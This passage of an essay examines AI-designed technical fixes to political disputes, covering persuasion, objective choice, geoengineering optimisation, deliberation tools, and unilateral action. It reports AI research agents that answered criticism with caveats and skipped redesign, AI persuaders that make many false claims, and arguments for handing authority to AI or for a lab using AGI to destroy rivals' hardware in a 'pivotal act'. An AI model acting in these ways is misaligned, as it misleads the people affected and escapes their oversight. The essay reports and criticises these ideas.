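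It is unclear whether this counts as manipulation, because the system persuades people with factual claims, but nobody can properly weigh 37 of them in a quarter of an hour. If people take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, they aren't responding to the reasons themselves. But more claims may also make each person more likely to hear the argument that matters to them, which would be a good reason to change their mind. We can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right. The false claims are easier to judge. A council that used such a system, knowing that nearly a third of what the system told residents was wrong, would be treating residents worse than the council that left the price out of its leaflet.

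A plant that the council openly proposes is more respectful than persuasion of that kind. Honest persuasion at a human pace is different, because residents can check the reasons and answer them, and the council may discover that it was wrong. Persuasion also wears off, whereas a 30-year contract stays in force for its full term. Hackenburg and colleagues found that five to ten months after the conversations, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. All these figures come from volunteers who heard one side of an issue in a survey, so the effect might be smaller in a real campaign with AI on both sides.

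The council can't entirely avoid persuasion, because someone has to explain the plant to the voters. If an AI does the explaining, it may persuade residents to support the plant with dozens of claims about brine and prices, without trying to change their views about thrift. Residents would find it harder to spot a misleading selection of facts there than in a leaflet, which gives everyone the same text to check.

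### Disclosure, alternatives and the aim

Whether the council respects or bypasses the residents depends on whether they know what it is doing, have a real alternative, and can contest its aim as well as its method.

| What the council does | Do residents know? | Do they have a real alternative? | Can they contest the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes the plant openly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Builds the plant unannounced | No | They can save water but not refuse the plant | No |
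| Leaves the costs out of the leaflet | In part | Yes | Only with a false idea of the price |
| Signs a contract to defeat rationing | Yes | Hardly any for 30 years | Only before it signs |
| Installs the pump after a vote | Yes | No | Yes |
| Puts a drug in the water | No | No | No |

Disclosure is the easiest of these to provide, and it prevents most manipulation. It doesn't help residents who are fully informed about a contract they can no longer leave. People also need to get the information early enough to use it, and in a form they can check.

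An alternative is real only if an ordinary household could reasonably choose it. Bottled water, for example, isn't a real alternative to tap water for a family that can't afford to wash in it. If a fix leaves no alternative, as with solar geoengineering, people's ability to contest its aim matters more, because they have no other way to refuse.

Residents can contest the aim only if they can challenge rationing itself, not just argue for 300 litres instead of 275. Those who can't challenge rationing are close to Lafont's blind deference, even if they understand every part of the pump. One vote isn't enough either, because in ten years many of the people living with the pump will not have voted for it, and they should be able to have it removed.

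## What changes when an AI frames the problem and designs the answer

Human engineers can also frame a problem badly. Weinberg, for example, treated the riots in Watts as a problem of hot weather. An AI system differs partly in degree, because it can produce far more designs than a firm of engineers, and some of them may be too complicated for anyone to check. But one system may also advise every side of a dispute, and it often has to turn a vague request into something it can calculate, which means deciding what the dispute is about.

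### More designs than anyone can look at

A town that asks an engineering firm how to end its water shortage might get three proposals, and councillors can ask why the firm left something out. An AI system could compare ten thousand designs and show the council the best three. The council still votes, but the system's ranking rule has already eliminated the other 9,997. If the system ranked designs by the price of water, a plan that kept the town small might never reach the council, even though nobody had decided to reject it.

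Recent climate research shows how fast such a search can be. Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, wrote a program that designs patterns of ocean cooling to undo warming in a simulated climate. It works through two simulated years in 91 blocks of eight days and adjusts the design 15 times in each block, or 1,365 times in all. Each adjustment uses one calculation of how every part of the design affects the result. Going from 5 adjustable parts to 30 hardly increased the computation needed, although the more detailed design worked less well.

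People can test a design without understanding it. Dubey and colleagues tested theirs in two other climate models, where it did better than cooling every band of ocean equally. But Brody, MacMartin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing stratospheric aerosol injection strategy optimization in CESM and UKESM*, searched for the best way to inject aerosols in two established climate models and got substantially different answers. A government with one design from each model would have no simple way to tell which suits the real atmosphere.

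Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI systems could make decisions "that people no longer understand or control". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Most people already don't understand much finance, but when a resident can't follow a technical design, another engineer can usually check it. That safeguard is lost if the design is too complicated for anyone to understand.

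The second engineer is also less useful if both sides of a dispute consult the same AI. Suppose each adviser has a one-in-ten chance of overlooking a good option. If the two sides' advisers err independently, both will overlook it one time in a hundred, but if both sides rely on the same model, both could overlook it one time in ten.

Using models from different companies may not help much, because models that draw on the same sources can make the same mistakes. Wichers's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* describes a study in which Miyazaki and Hall asked five major chatbots from rival companies for voting advice on behalf of simulated Japanese voters. All five consistently recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning preferences, although more moderate parties held similar positions on the issues tested. They did so because they had free access to the party's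 website and newspaper, while most major Japanese news outlets had blocked them. They also sometimes treated the party's newspaper as independent journalism.

A shared adviser has one advantage. If both sides told it what they actually wanted, it could find an option that neither could see while guessing at the other's aims, like the one Follett and the other reader found in the library.

### Three meanings of conflict

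Suppose a minister asks an AI system to "reduce conflict over immigration". To search for designs, the system needs an objective function, a formula that scores each design, but the request doesn't contain one. The minister could want to reduce hostile incidents, competition for homes, or the gap between policy and what voters want.

In a hypothetical country, 100,000 households arrive each year and another 110,000 already living there are looking for a home. Builders finish 150,000 homes, so 60,000 households go without. The median voter would admit 60,000 households, with as many voters wanting more immigration than that as wanting less. The police record 1,000 hostile incidents a year. The system compares three designs: software that makes angry posts about immigration harder to find, factories that build 60,000 more homes a year, and automated border checks that limit arrivals to 60,000.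 The effects on incidents below are invented, but the other figures follow from this description.

| Design | Hostile incidents | Households without a home | Gap from the median voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Software that hides angry posts | 400 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Factory-built homes | 700 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Automated border checks | 800 | 20,000 | 0 |

If the system minimises hostile incidents, it picks the software, which does nothing about what made people angry. If it minimises the number of homeless households, it picks the factories, which resemble Weinberg's desalination plant and would satisfy anyone whose only complaint was the housing shortage. If it minimises the gap from the median voter, it picks the border checks, which turn 40,000 households away. No column of the table includes those households, and a system that counted them might rank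 the border checks last.

Suppose the minister says she meant the voters' wishes. The system must still make a choice that looks purely technical. Say five voters each represent a fifth of the electorate, and they prefer to admit 20,000, 40,000, 60,000, 80,000 and 200,000 households respectively. If *x* is the number admitted and *p* is the number a voter prefers, the system could choose the *x* that minimizes the sum of |*x* − *p*| over all five voters, which is the median, 60,000. Or it could minimize the sum of (*x* − *p*)², as programmers often do because squares are easier to work with. That gives the mean, 80,000, because squaring gives more weight to the voter who is furthest away. The choice of exponent, which the minister has probably never seen, would therefore determine whether another 20,000 households are admitted each year.

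A good human adviser would ask the minister what she meant, and an AI system can ask too. It can also work out a full design for each meaning, which would be expensive for a firm of engineers, and show her that one leads to software, another to houses and another to border checks. This would show her that she is choosing an objective, but it wouldn't make her the right person to choose it, because voters and would-be immigrants also have a stake in what counts as the conflict.

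### Machine-designed geoengineering

Researchers have been working on this kind of design for solar geoengineering since at least 2019, when Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, proposed using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the score each one earns. In every simulated year, the program would choose one of ten amounts of aerosol for each of 73 bands of latitude, which allows 10⁷³ combinations. For each place on Earth they suggested calculating

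*a*|Δ*P*| + *b*|Δ*T*|

where Δ*P* is the change in rainfall from the pre-industrial average, Δ*T* is the change in temperature, and *a* and *b* are weights. The program would try to make the largest of these values as small as possible.

The formula contains several value judgements. It protects whichever region changes most. Suppose one design leaves nine regions with a value of 1 and the tenth with 5, and another leaves all ten with 3. The program would choose the second design, although it causes more than twice as much change in total (30 against 14). That choice would suit someone who cares most about the worst-off region, but not someone who cares about the total. The formula also counts any departure from the pre-industrial climate as harm, even where farmers have come to depend on additional rain. Somebody also has to set *a* and *b*, which determine how many degrees of warming count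 as much as a given loss of rain. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold offered the formula as a simple starting point and mentioned that a more advanced one could take account of population density, which would shift protection from thinly populated regions to crowded ones.

Later researchers applied the idea in simulations. Agrawal and Schroder de Witt's *Utilizing AI emulators to Model Stratospheric* (2023) described a project to learn injection strategies for various objectives. In Quan, Koll and colleagues' *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a program controlled the aerosols in a simplified climate model. It learned stable and plausible strategies within several dozen simulations, and the best strategy depended on when the geoengineering began.

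Dubey and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the objective matters. They warmed the simulated oceans by 4°C and had their program look for a pattern of cooling that would bring temperatures on land back to normal. The first version aimed only at the average temperature over all land, while the second also had to get the distribution of temperatures right. Both removed a similar share of the warming, more than 90 per cent in the second case. But the first version concentrated its cooling on the equator and dried out the tropics there. The second spread its cooling more widely, used about 10 per cent more of it, and left an error in equatorial rainfall nearly ten times smaller.

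A government that looked only at average land temperature would have seen two equally good designs, one of them slightly cheaper. Checking with other climate models wouldn't have helped, because optimizing for the average concentrated the cooling on the equator in all three models. Dubey and colleagues conclude that designers should also check quantities the program wasn't set to improve. This is sensible, but someone has to think of the right quantity first, and the people who would lose rain may be the most likely to think of it.

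These demonstrations used simplified climates and are not plans for the real one. Dubey's program cooled the sea surface directly and left out the aerosols. It took its target, the climate before the warming, as given. Countries that want different temperatures disagree about that target, and a better program would reach the chosen target more precisely without settling the disagreement.

### What engineers can test and what they can't

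In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and its performance on open-ended ones.

Part of their evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an AI agent, along with six days, $3,000 for using the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' papers as they would grade conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers clearly rejected both of their papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

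The logs showed that this happened because both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats to their findings instead of changing the design. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with another company's model and software, which failed in nearly all the same ways.

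Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had done the work, and companies have since released stronger models. Still, these failures would be serious in a political dispute. If residents opposed a desalination plant because they feared growth, an agent that answers criticism with caveats might add a paragraph about growth to its plan, while someone who understood the objection might drop the plant.

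More capable models may close part of this gap, but a device is also easier to test than its effect on a community. Engineers can test hundreds of membranes and throw away the ones that let salt through. To learn whether a town can live with a desalination plant, the council has to build it and wait years. By then, some people who disliked the result may have left and others will have moved in because of the plant, so a survey will overstate how satisfied the town is with it. Nobody can observe the same town without the plant for comparison. Residents who disagree about growth will also disagree about whether the result is a success.

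Medicine is an intermediate case. Kapoor and colleagues grant that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and they want people to ask how testing could become faster, for example through computer simulation. But doctors and patients mostly agree on what a drug is for. A council could run a similar trial by hiring a small mobile plant for two summers and letting residents vote on whether to keep it. The council would learn something, but residents might tolerate a plant for two summers and still refuse one for thirty years.

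If AI keeps improving fastest at tasks whose results people can test, it will offer disputing parties many excellent devices and fewer good ideas for institutions, such as schemes for sharing scarce water. The devices will also come with clearer evidence, so the parties may choose them even when an institution would serve them better. Kapoor and colleagues would not accept this as a reason to keep technology out and leave institutions as they are. They criticise people who treat existing arrangements as fixed, and mention the resistance to self-driving cars even though these are safer than human drivers. The better response is to put as much effort into designing institutions as into designing devices, although institutions take longer to design because the people who will live under them have to take part.

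### AI that helps people argue

An AI can also work on the argument instead of the options. The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher of public reasoning. Tessler and colleagues presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts statements for the whole group, and a second model predicts how much each member would agree with each draft. The members rate and criticize the draft with the best predicted support, and the system uses their ratings and criticisms to write a revised statement.

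More than 5,700 people took part in the tests, on subjects that included Brexit, immigration and climate change. They preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators, though only about 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. This is good evidence that a machine can draft a common position at least as well as a person. It doesn't show that group members understood each other better, because they never talked to each other.

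Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, call the Habermas Machine "deliberation without citizens". In a good argument, people change their minds because someone has given them a reason. With the Habermas Machine, Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue, people shift their positions because an algorithm has calculated what they will find acceptable. They exaggerate a little in saying that participants only rank statements, since participants also write opinions and criticisms. But they are right that participants send all of this to the machine, not to each other.

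They also object to how the topics were chosen. A language model generated questions that might divide people, based on a small set of examples. Wichers adds that the researchers then vetted the questions to reduce the risk of offensive comments. A society can be united behind something unjust, and a system designed to find divisive questions won't raise that injustice. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that people in a democracy must be able to decide what goes on the agenda, which they couldn't do here.

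Oleart and Palomo Hernández see the machine as part of a wider solutionism, the approach to technology that Morozov criticised, here applied to democracy itself. They observed European Union citizens' panels, in which randomly chosen citizens discuss policy. For a panel on virtual worlds, organisers gave participants goggles to meet as avatars in a virtual European Commission, but held nearly the whole session by ordinary video call. For another panel, organisers used an image generator to create faces for the people a policy was meant to help. Several of the images showed women of colour, who were mostly missing from the panel. Oleart and Palomo Hernández think such tools depoliticise a dispute by making its difficulties look like matters of translation, speed and scale, and by drawing attention away from the parties, unions and movements that can force a government to act. They call the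 technology another shortcut, in Lafont's sense.

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who helped define the techno-fix, points out in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that Tessler and colleagues measured agreement but not whether participants came to trust or respect the people they disagreed with. Participants also thought the machine's statements were less biased than the human ones. Sætra worries that people who consider a machine neutral will examine its statements less critically, which would make it "a consensus machine" instead of a tool for deliberation.

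Defenders of such systems have several replies. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that people may still hold different views after deliberating, and they found that successful statements included dissenters' points as well as the majority's position. They have also said they don't plan to release the machine for public use. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that AI can bring deliberation to far more people than could fit in one assembly, but she accepts that this only approximates the ideal of everyone thinking together. James Fishkin, who runs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, co-wrote a paper arguing that technology, including AI moderators, has increased the amount of deliberation and improved its quality.

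Landemore's argument is strongest when one compares the machine with what most citizens have now, which is no deliberation. The critics want to revive mass organisations, but they acknowledge that these have been hollowed out and don't explain how to bring the members back. Their complaint about the agenda is harder to answer. If a ministry used the machine on immigration, it would get a statement that many people could accept, but the ministry would have chosen the question.

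Wichers thinks no improvement in the objective could fix this, because any AI system has to optimise something, and optimising agreement means deciding in advance that agreement is the goal. This is a fair criticism of the Habermas Machine, but it applies less to some other designs. A system could instead look for two or three statements in which each side recognises its own view, and report that they conflict. It would still be optimising something, but it would leave the dispute for people to settle. Wichers herself wants AI that maps lines of conflict without choosing a side.

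A new Japanese party, Team Mirai, tried something close to this before the 2026 lower house election. It ran a chatbot that explained its policies to voters and asked what they thought. Wichers reports that the chatbot handled more than 38,000 questions and collected over 6,000 suggestions. Voters were worried about rising prices, and other parties promised to cut the consumption tax. A sizeable minority of voters doubted that this was wise, partly because the tax pays for social programmes, and Team Mirai decided to represent them. It won 11 seats with almost 7 per cent of the vote, more than double its target. This doesn't show how many votes the party gained from the chatbot, but the party itself decided what to do with the suggestions, and voters could punish it for choosing badly.

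The part of the chatbot's code that Team Mirai published included a list of blocked terms, which limited the answers on some subjects. The chatbot ran on Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and Claude has limits of its own. A Japanese voter who got a limited answer might not know whether the party or an American company had set the limit.

A tool like this could also improve the design of technical fixes. Hurlbut's plan for stem cells failed partly because he misjudged what people objected to. Before ordering a desalination plant, a council could use a chatbot to collect residents' objections, then publish them. It might learn that half of its critics cared about growth, not water. Designers would then have a better brief, and residents could check the design against it.

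### Developers' rules

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to give balanced information on contested questions and, by default, to keep its opinions on divisive political topics to itself. It also asks Claude to respect people's right to make their own choices and to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid a model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including through selective emphasis or by omitting relevant facts.

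These rules are relevant to technical fixes, but they are easiest to apply to conversations. A model that refuses to say whether immigration is good or bad can still choose the objective that leads to border checks. Neither document, in those versions, gives specific guidance on designing technology to make a political dispute unnecessary. The rule against selective emphasis could reasonably extend to such designs. A model working on a contested problem would then have to tell the user which objective it used and what it would have designed under the main alternatives.

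Respect for a user's choices also has a limit here, because the people who have to live with a fix are often not the user. If the council is the user, a model that does what the council wants respects the council's autonomy but not necessarily the residents'. The rule about concentrated power would cover a council that used the plant to make itself impossible to remove, but probably not one that only wanted to avoid an argument. Human oversight has the same difficulty. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*), but an engineer who can stop the system at any time may know nothing about the town.

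### Governing a society and completing a task

The same article set off a public dispute in November 2026 about how much people should leave to AI. Mills reported that some employees at Anthropic think humanity will hand over authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. Elsewhere he had said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

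Executives at other companies disagreed. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already argued in a Harvard lecture that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. He said people in the industry agree only that this is inevitable, not that it would be good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

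Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, though Axios stood by its article. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He opposes letting AI govern society, but distinguished this from letting it complete a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) reports him saying that more freedom for AI in such work is clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different.

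He has a point about the slogans, since all these companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision. His distinction is useful too, and it works well for his own examples. Nearly everyone wants cancer patients to live, so an AI that designs a drug isn't deciding anything people disagree about. (Who gets the drug, and at what price, is another matter.)

The distinction doesn't work as well for contested problems, because completing a task can involve governing. An AI asked to "reduce conflict over immigration" has a client and may produce ordinary engineering, such as a factory or a border gate. But if it chooses the objective, it also makes the political decision of whether the country gets houses or border checks. An AI that cools the planet by aiming at the average temperature also makes a political decision. A practical test is whether people on both sides of the dispute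 would accept the formula the system uses to score its designs. If they would, as with the cancer drug, the system is completing a task. Otherwise, somebody with the authority has to choose the formula before the design begins.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a different safeguard, limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, made the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve.

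A limit on capability would help keep the calculations simple enough for human engineers to check, but it would not address the choice of objective. Squaring the distance between a policy and what each voter wants doesn't require superintelligence, and a system that anyone could understand would still have sent those 20,000 households a different answer.

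## Who may put a disputed solution to use

Suppose that in 2045 heat kills hundreds of thousands of people a year in one large, hot country. Governments have argued about stratospheric aerosol injection for a decade without agreeing, and the country has the aircraft to start alone. It must decide whether to wait for permission that may never come or cool the whole planet on its own judgement.

### The emergency argument

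The case for going ahead runs as follows:

1. A grave harm is coming.
2. General agreement will come too late to prevent it.
3. The fix would prevent the harm and do less damage than it prevents.
4. So someone who is able to use the fix may do so without general agreement.

A milder version, about research, has been influential since 2006, when the atmospheric chemist and Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen reopened the debate on geoengineering. Crutzen thought that cutting emissions was "by far the preferred way" to deal with climate change, but called the hope that the world would do it "a pious wish". The philosopher Stephen Gardiner reconstructs and criticises this reasoning in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010). In his reconstruction, people later this century may have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering. Geoengineering would be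 the lesser evil, but they can choose it only if scientists start serious research now.

Gardiner distrusts claims of emergency, because people often make them to get an exemption from ordinary moral rules. He would ask how likely the catastrophe is, and whether research on a remedy makes the catastrophe more likely by weakening efforts to cut emissions. Horton, who studies solar geoengineering at Harvard, reported that researchers had become increasingly united in their scepticism about the emergency framing, and argued for dropping it. These objections are of little help in 2045, when the country can already count the deaths.

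The second premise depends on why agreement is late. Gardiner sees an important moral difference between preparing for an emergency and preparing for one that your own failures will cause. Someone who puts others in danger owes them more than a bad way out: she should help them find a better one, and compensate them if the way out burdens them. He thinks that if today's rich countries leave later generations with nothing but aerosols, those countries might owe them a very large compensation fund, or even have to run the risks of geoengineering themselves. So a country that has blocked emissions cuts for thirty years is badly placed to complain that nobody can agree, but a poor country that emitted little can fairly make that complaint.

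Some people accept the argument only for victims of this kind, holding that desperate nations would be justified in geoengineering and that developed nations should help them by doing the research. Gardiner (2013), in *The Desperation Argument for Geoengineering*, judged two versions of this view inadequate. He added that asking only whether the act would be justified obscures other ethical questions. One such question is what the desperate country would owe a farmer abroad who loses rainfall as a result.

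The third premise requires the fix to be better than the alternatives as well as better than the catastrophe. Gardiner points out that you would pull a drowning toddler out of a pond without asking how he got there, but if you only expected toddlers to fall in, you could build a wall around the pond. He suggests a crash programme to make clean energy very cheap, a reserve of solar panels for emergency installation, and a robust programme to help climate refugees. These alternatives are good reasons not to put everything into geoengineering research now. They have less force once the emergency has arrived, because particles could lower temperatures within months and solar panels could not.

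Gardiner also offers a parody in which parents take their children out of school and train them for combat, because climate chaos might one day force the family to choose between starving and fighting, and fighting would be the lesser evil. Most people would think the parents were evading their responsibility to help prevent the chaos. The comparison is a little unfair to geoengineering research, which might help everyone, while the family prepares only to save itself. But it shows that preparations for a disaster aren't justified just because they would be useful if it came.

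Even if all three premises are true, it follows only that "someone" may act. Some philosophers think a climate emergency could be a genuine moral dilemma, in which geoengineering would be wrong even if it were the best option. Svoboda, in *Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument*, points out that this view relies on the controversial claim that such dilemmas exist, and that it may leave people without guidance when they most need it. It seems simpler to say that the hot country might be justified and still owe the farmer something.

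If anyone insists that the country needs the world's consent, it has a good reply: the people dying of heat never consented to the emissions that are killing them, and waiting imposes more of that risk on them. This shows that doing nothing isn't neutral, but not that the country may put the farmer at risk, since she may have emitted even less than its own citizens did. Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, a lawyer at the University of Amsterdam, describes solar geoengineering as answering "one experiment on the climate system with a second". Somebody has to weigh the two risks, and under the emergency argument that would be whoever has the aircraft.

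### One mistake among ten countries

Leaving the decision to whoever can act goes wrong even if everyone is honest and wants only the common good, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed. Suppose ten countries can each deploy a fix that would in fact do more harm than good. Each studies it carefully, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that a given country holds back is 0.95, so the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

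1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or about 40 per cent, eight times the risk with only one country. In general it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, where *N* is the number of actors and *p* is each one's chance of error. The nine countries that judged correctly can't make up for the one that didn't.

Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released one or two dozen European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but hadn't. He expected the rabbits to provide a touch of home and some hunting, but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

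Voting greatly reduces the risk in this model. If a country needed one other to agree, the chance of deployment would fall from 40 per cent to about 9 per cent. If it needed a majority of the ten, the chance would be about three in a million.

These figures assume that the countries make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that all ten rely on the same climate model, and that the model has a 5 per cent chance of making a harmful fix look good. Then either all of them want to deploy it or none does, so the chance of deployment is 5 per cent whether they act alone or vote. Assuming independence therefore makes acting alone look more dangerous and voting safer. Real governments are somewhere between these two cases, because they read much of the same research and may consult the same AI system. Checking the fix with a second climate model, built by a rival team, might protect them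 better than a second vote.

The curse is worst for fixes that are only slightly harmful, because those are the easiest to misjudge. The curse also assumes that every country is trying to judge the common good, but on a contested problem some may want the fix whatever it does to others. If each of the ten countries also had a separate 10 per cent chance of wanting it for selfish reasons, the chance that at least one went ahead would rise to 79 per cent.

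A country that knows about the curse can allow for it. Bostrom and his co-authors advise it to decide as if it were the most optimistic of those able to act, because its decision makes a difference only if it is. In one of their models, each of four actors should go ahead only if it estimates the benefit to be at least one standard deviation above zero, while a lone actor needs only a positive estimate. Their slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" describes an alternative, in which the country keeps its own opinion but defers to the group when deciding whether to act.

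The hot country could object that the other nine aren't dying of heat. If they hold back because the fix would do nothing for them, their restraint is poor evidence that the fix is harmful. But if their scientists expect it to disrupt the monsoon, the hot country should take that seriously, because its own citizens depend on the monsoon too. It needs to know the others' reasons, which it can learn only by talking to them.

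*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that much of what we now call progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg, for instance, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged dissent so strongly that a bias towards acting alone may have done some good. Ellsberg's case also differs from that of a country that cools the planet, because he gave the public information to debate, while the country would change everyone's weather before the debate was settled.

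### Pivotal acts

People who worry about AI have a version of the emergency argument in which the fix is AI itself. A pivotal act, as they use the term, is one by which a single group with advanced AI changes the world's course alone. The usual example involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, sets out reasoning that he had heard from dozens of people:

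1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes a safe one but other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the hardware of all the others.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, accepts the first two steps, except that he says the whole world, not just the leading group, would be letting the others continue. He thinks the third step doesn't follow. A company will probably develop other surprising abilities long before it has AGI. It could demonstrate them to influential outsiders who doubt the danger, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation.

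He also thinks the plan does damage before anyone carries it out. Rivals who hear of it will race harder and may fear for their physical safety. New employees who question it will seem like possible traitors. If the group does get a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves, and the system might be deceptive in ways nobody has noticed. Critch agrees that humanity should be able to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, for example with electromagnetic pulses that disable computers, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan the shutdown.

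In a later post, Critch proposed aiming for the same result through a process shared among many institutions and states. It could happen piece by piece, so that no single step would change the whole world at once. He described one possible outcome as an "AI immune system", a far more secure internet with a network of pulse emitters that would disable any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI.

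Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had given burning all GPUs (the chips that run most AI) as an example of a pivotal act, asked who would control the emitters, who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen a frightening example on purpose, because a plan sounds gentler when its author leaves the coercion vague. Another critic said that "safer" can mean either causing less harm yourself or reducing harm overall. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they made it less likely that a test would hurt someone, but the lack of tests did much more harm. A group that renounces pivotal acts may likewise do less harm itself but leave everyone exposed to somebody else's AI. A reader of the first post objected more bluntly that "Humanity should do X" isn't a plan if nobody can get the United Nations to care.

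Much of this disagreement depends on how likely disaster is without a dramatic act, and whether governments can be persuaded in time. The unilateralist's curse gives even a pessimist some reason to side with Critch. A group that launches a pivotal act will be confident that its AI is safe, and the most confident group is the most likely to be overconfident. If five companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly trusting an unsafe system, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent. But Yudkowsky's questions are also fair. A group of states that disables other people's computers also uses force on people who never agreed to it, so sharing the decision more widely doesn't remove the need for permission.

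### What could count as permission

The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong observed in *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016) that people who require consent to geoengineering rarely discuss what consent means. Agreement from every country would be the clearest form, but it would let one country's mistake block a good project, just as allowing countries to act alone lets one country's mistake start a bad one. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the god Baldr could return from the dead only if everything in the world wept for him, and a single giantess refused. If aerosols were worth using and each of 190 countries had an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one would block them would be about 85 per cent. A government's consent also isn't the same as its people's consent, particularly where they can't vote it out.

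Hypothetical consent is easier to get than actual consent. A surgeon operates on an unconscious accident victim because the victim would almost certainly agree if he could speak. The surgeon can assume this because nearly everyone wants to live. Nobody can assume that the farmer who might lose her rain would agree. She may care more about this year's harvest than about the world's average temperature, and people who think it wrong to manipulate nature might refuse even if they stood to gain. When people say that everyone would agree to a solution to a contested problem, they usually mean that everyone who shared their values would.

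Most proposals therefore rely on representation, in which a body with the right to speak for the people affected decides for them. In 2009 Steve Rayner and other British academics drew up the Oxford Principles, which are still the best-known rules for geoengineering:

- Governments should regulate geoengineering as a public good.
- The public should take part in decisions about it.
- Researchers should disclose their plans and publish their results openly.
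- Independent bodies should assess the effects.
- Rules for governing the technology should exist before anyone deploys it.

In 2018 Gardiner and Augustin Fragnière argued that the Oxford Principles are mostly about procedure and leave out much of the ethics. Their alternative, the Tollgate Principles, puts more weight on justice, respect and legitimacy. Under these, whoever authorises geoengineering would have to act on behalf of everyone it affects, including future generations, and take nature into account. A coalition of thirty rich countries could largely meet the Oxford Principles by consulting its citizens, publishing its research and writing careful rules. It would still fail the Tollgate Principles unless it could show that it represented the farmer and her grandchildren.

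No existing body clearly passes that test. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu has as many votes as India, and people who aren't born yet have none. Someone who wants to use aerosols could reply that nobody authorised the burning of coal in this way either. That is a good point against anyone who thinks the present course is legitimate, but it doesn't authorise the use of aerosols. In practice, the Tollgate Principles might rule out deployment for decades, which is a serious drawback for someone who expects great harm from warming.

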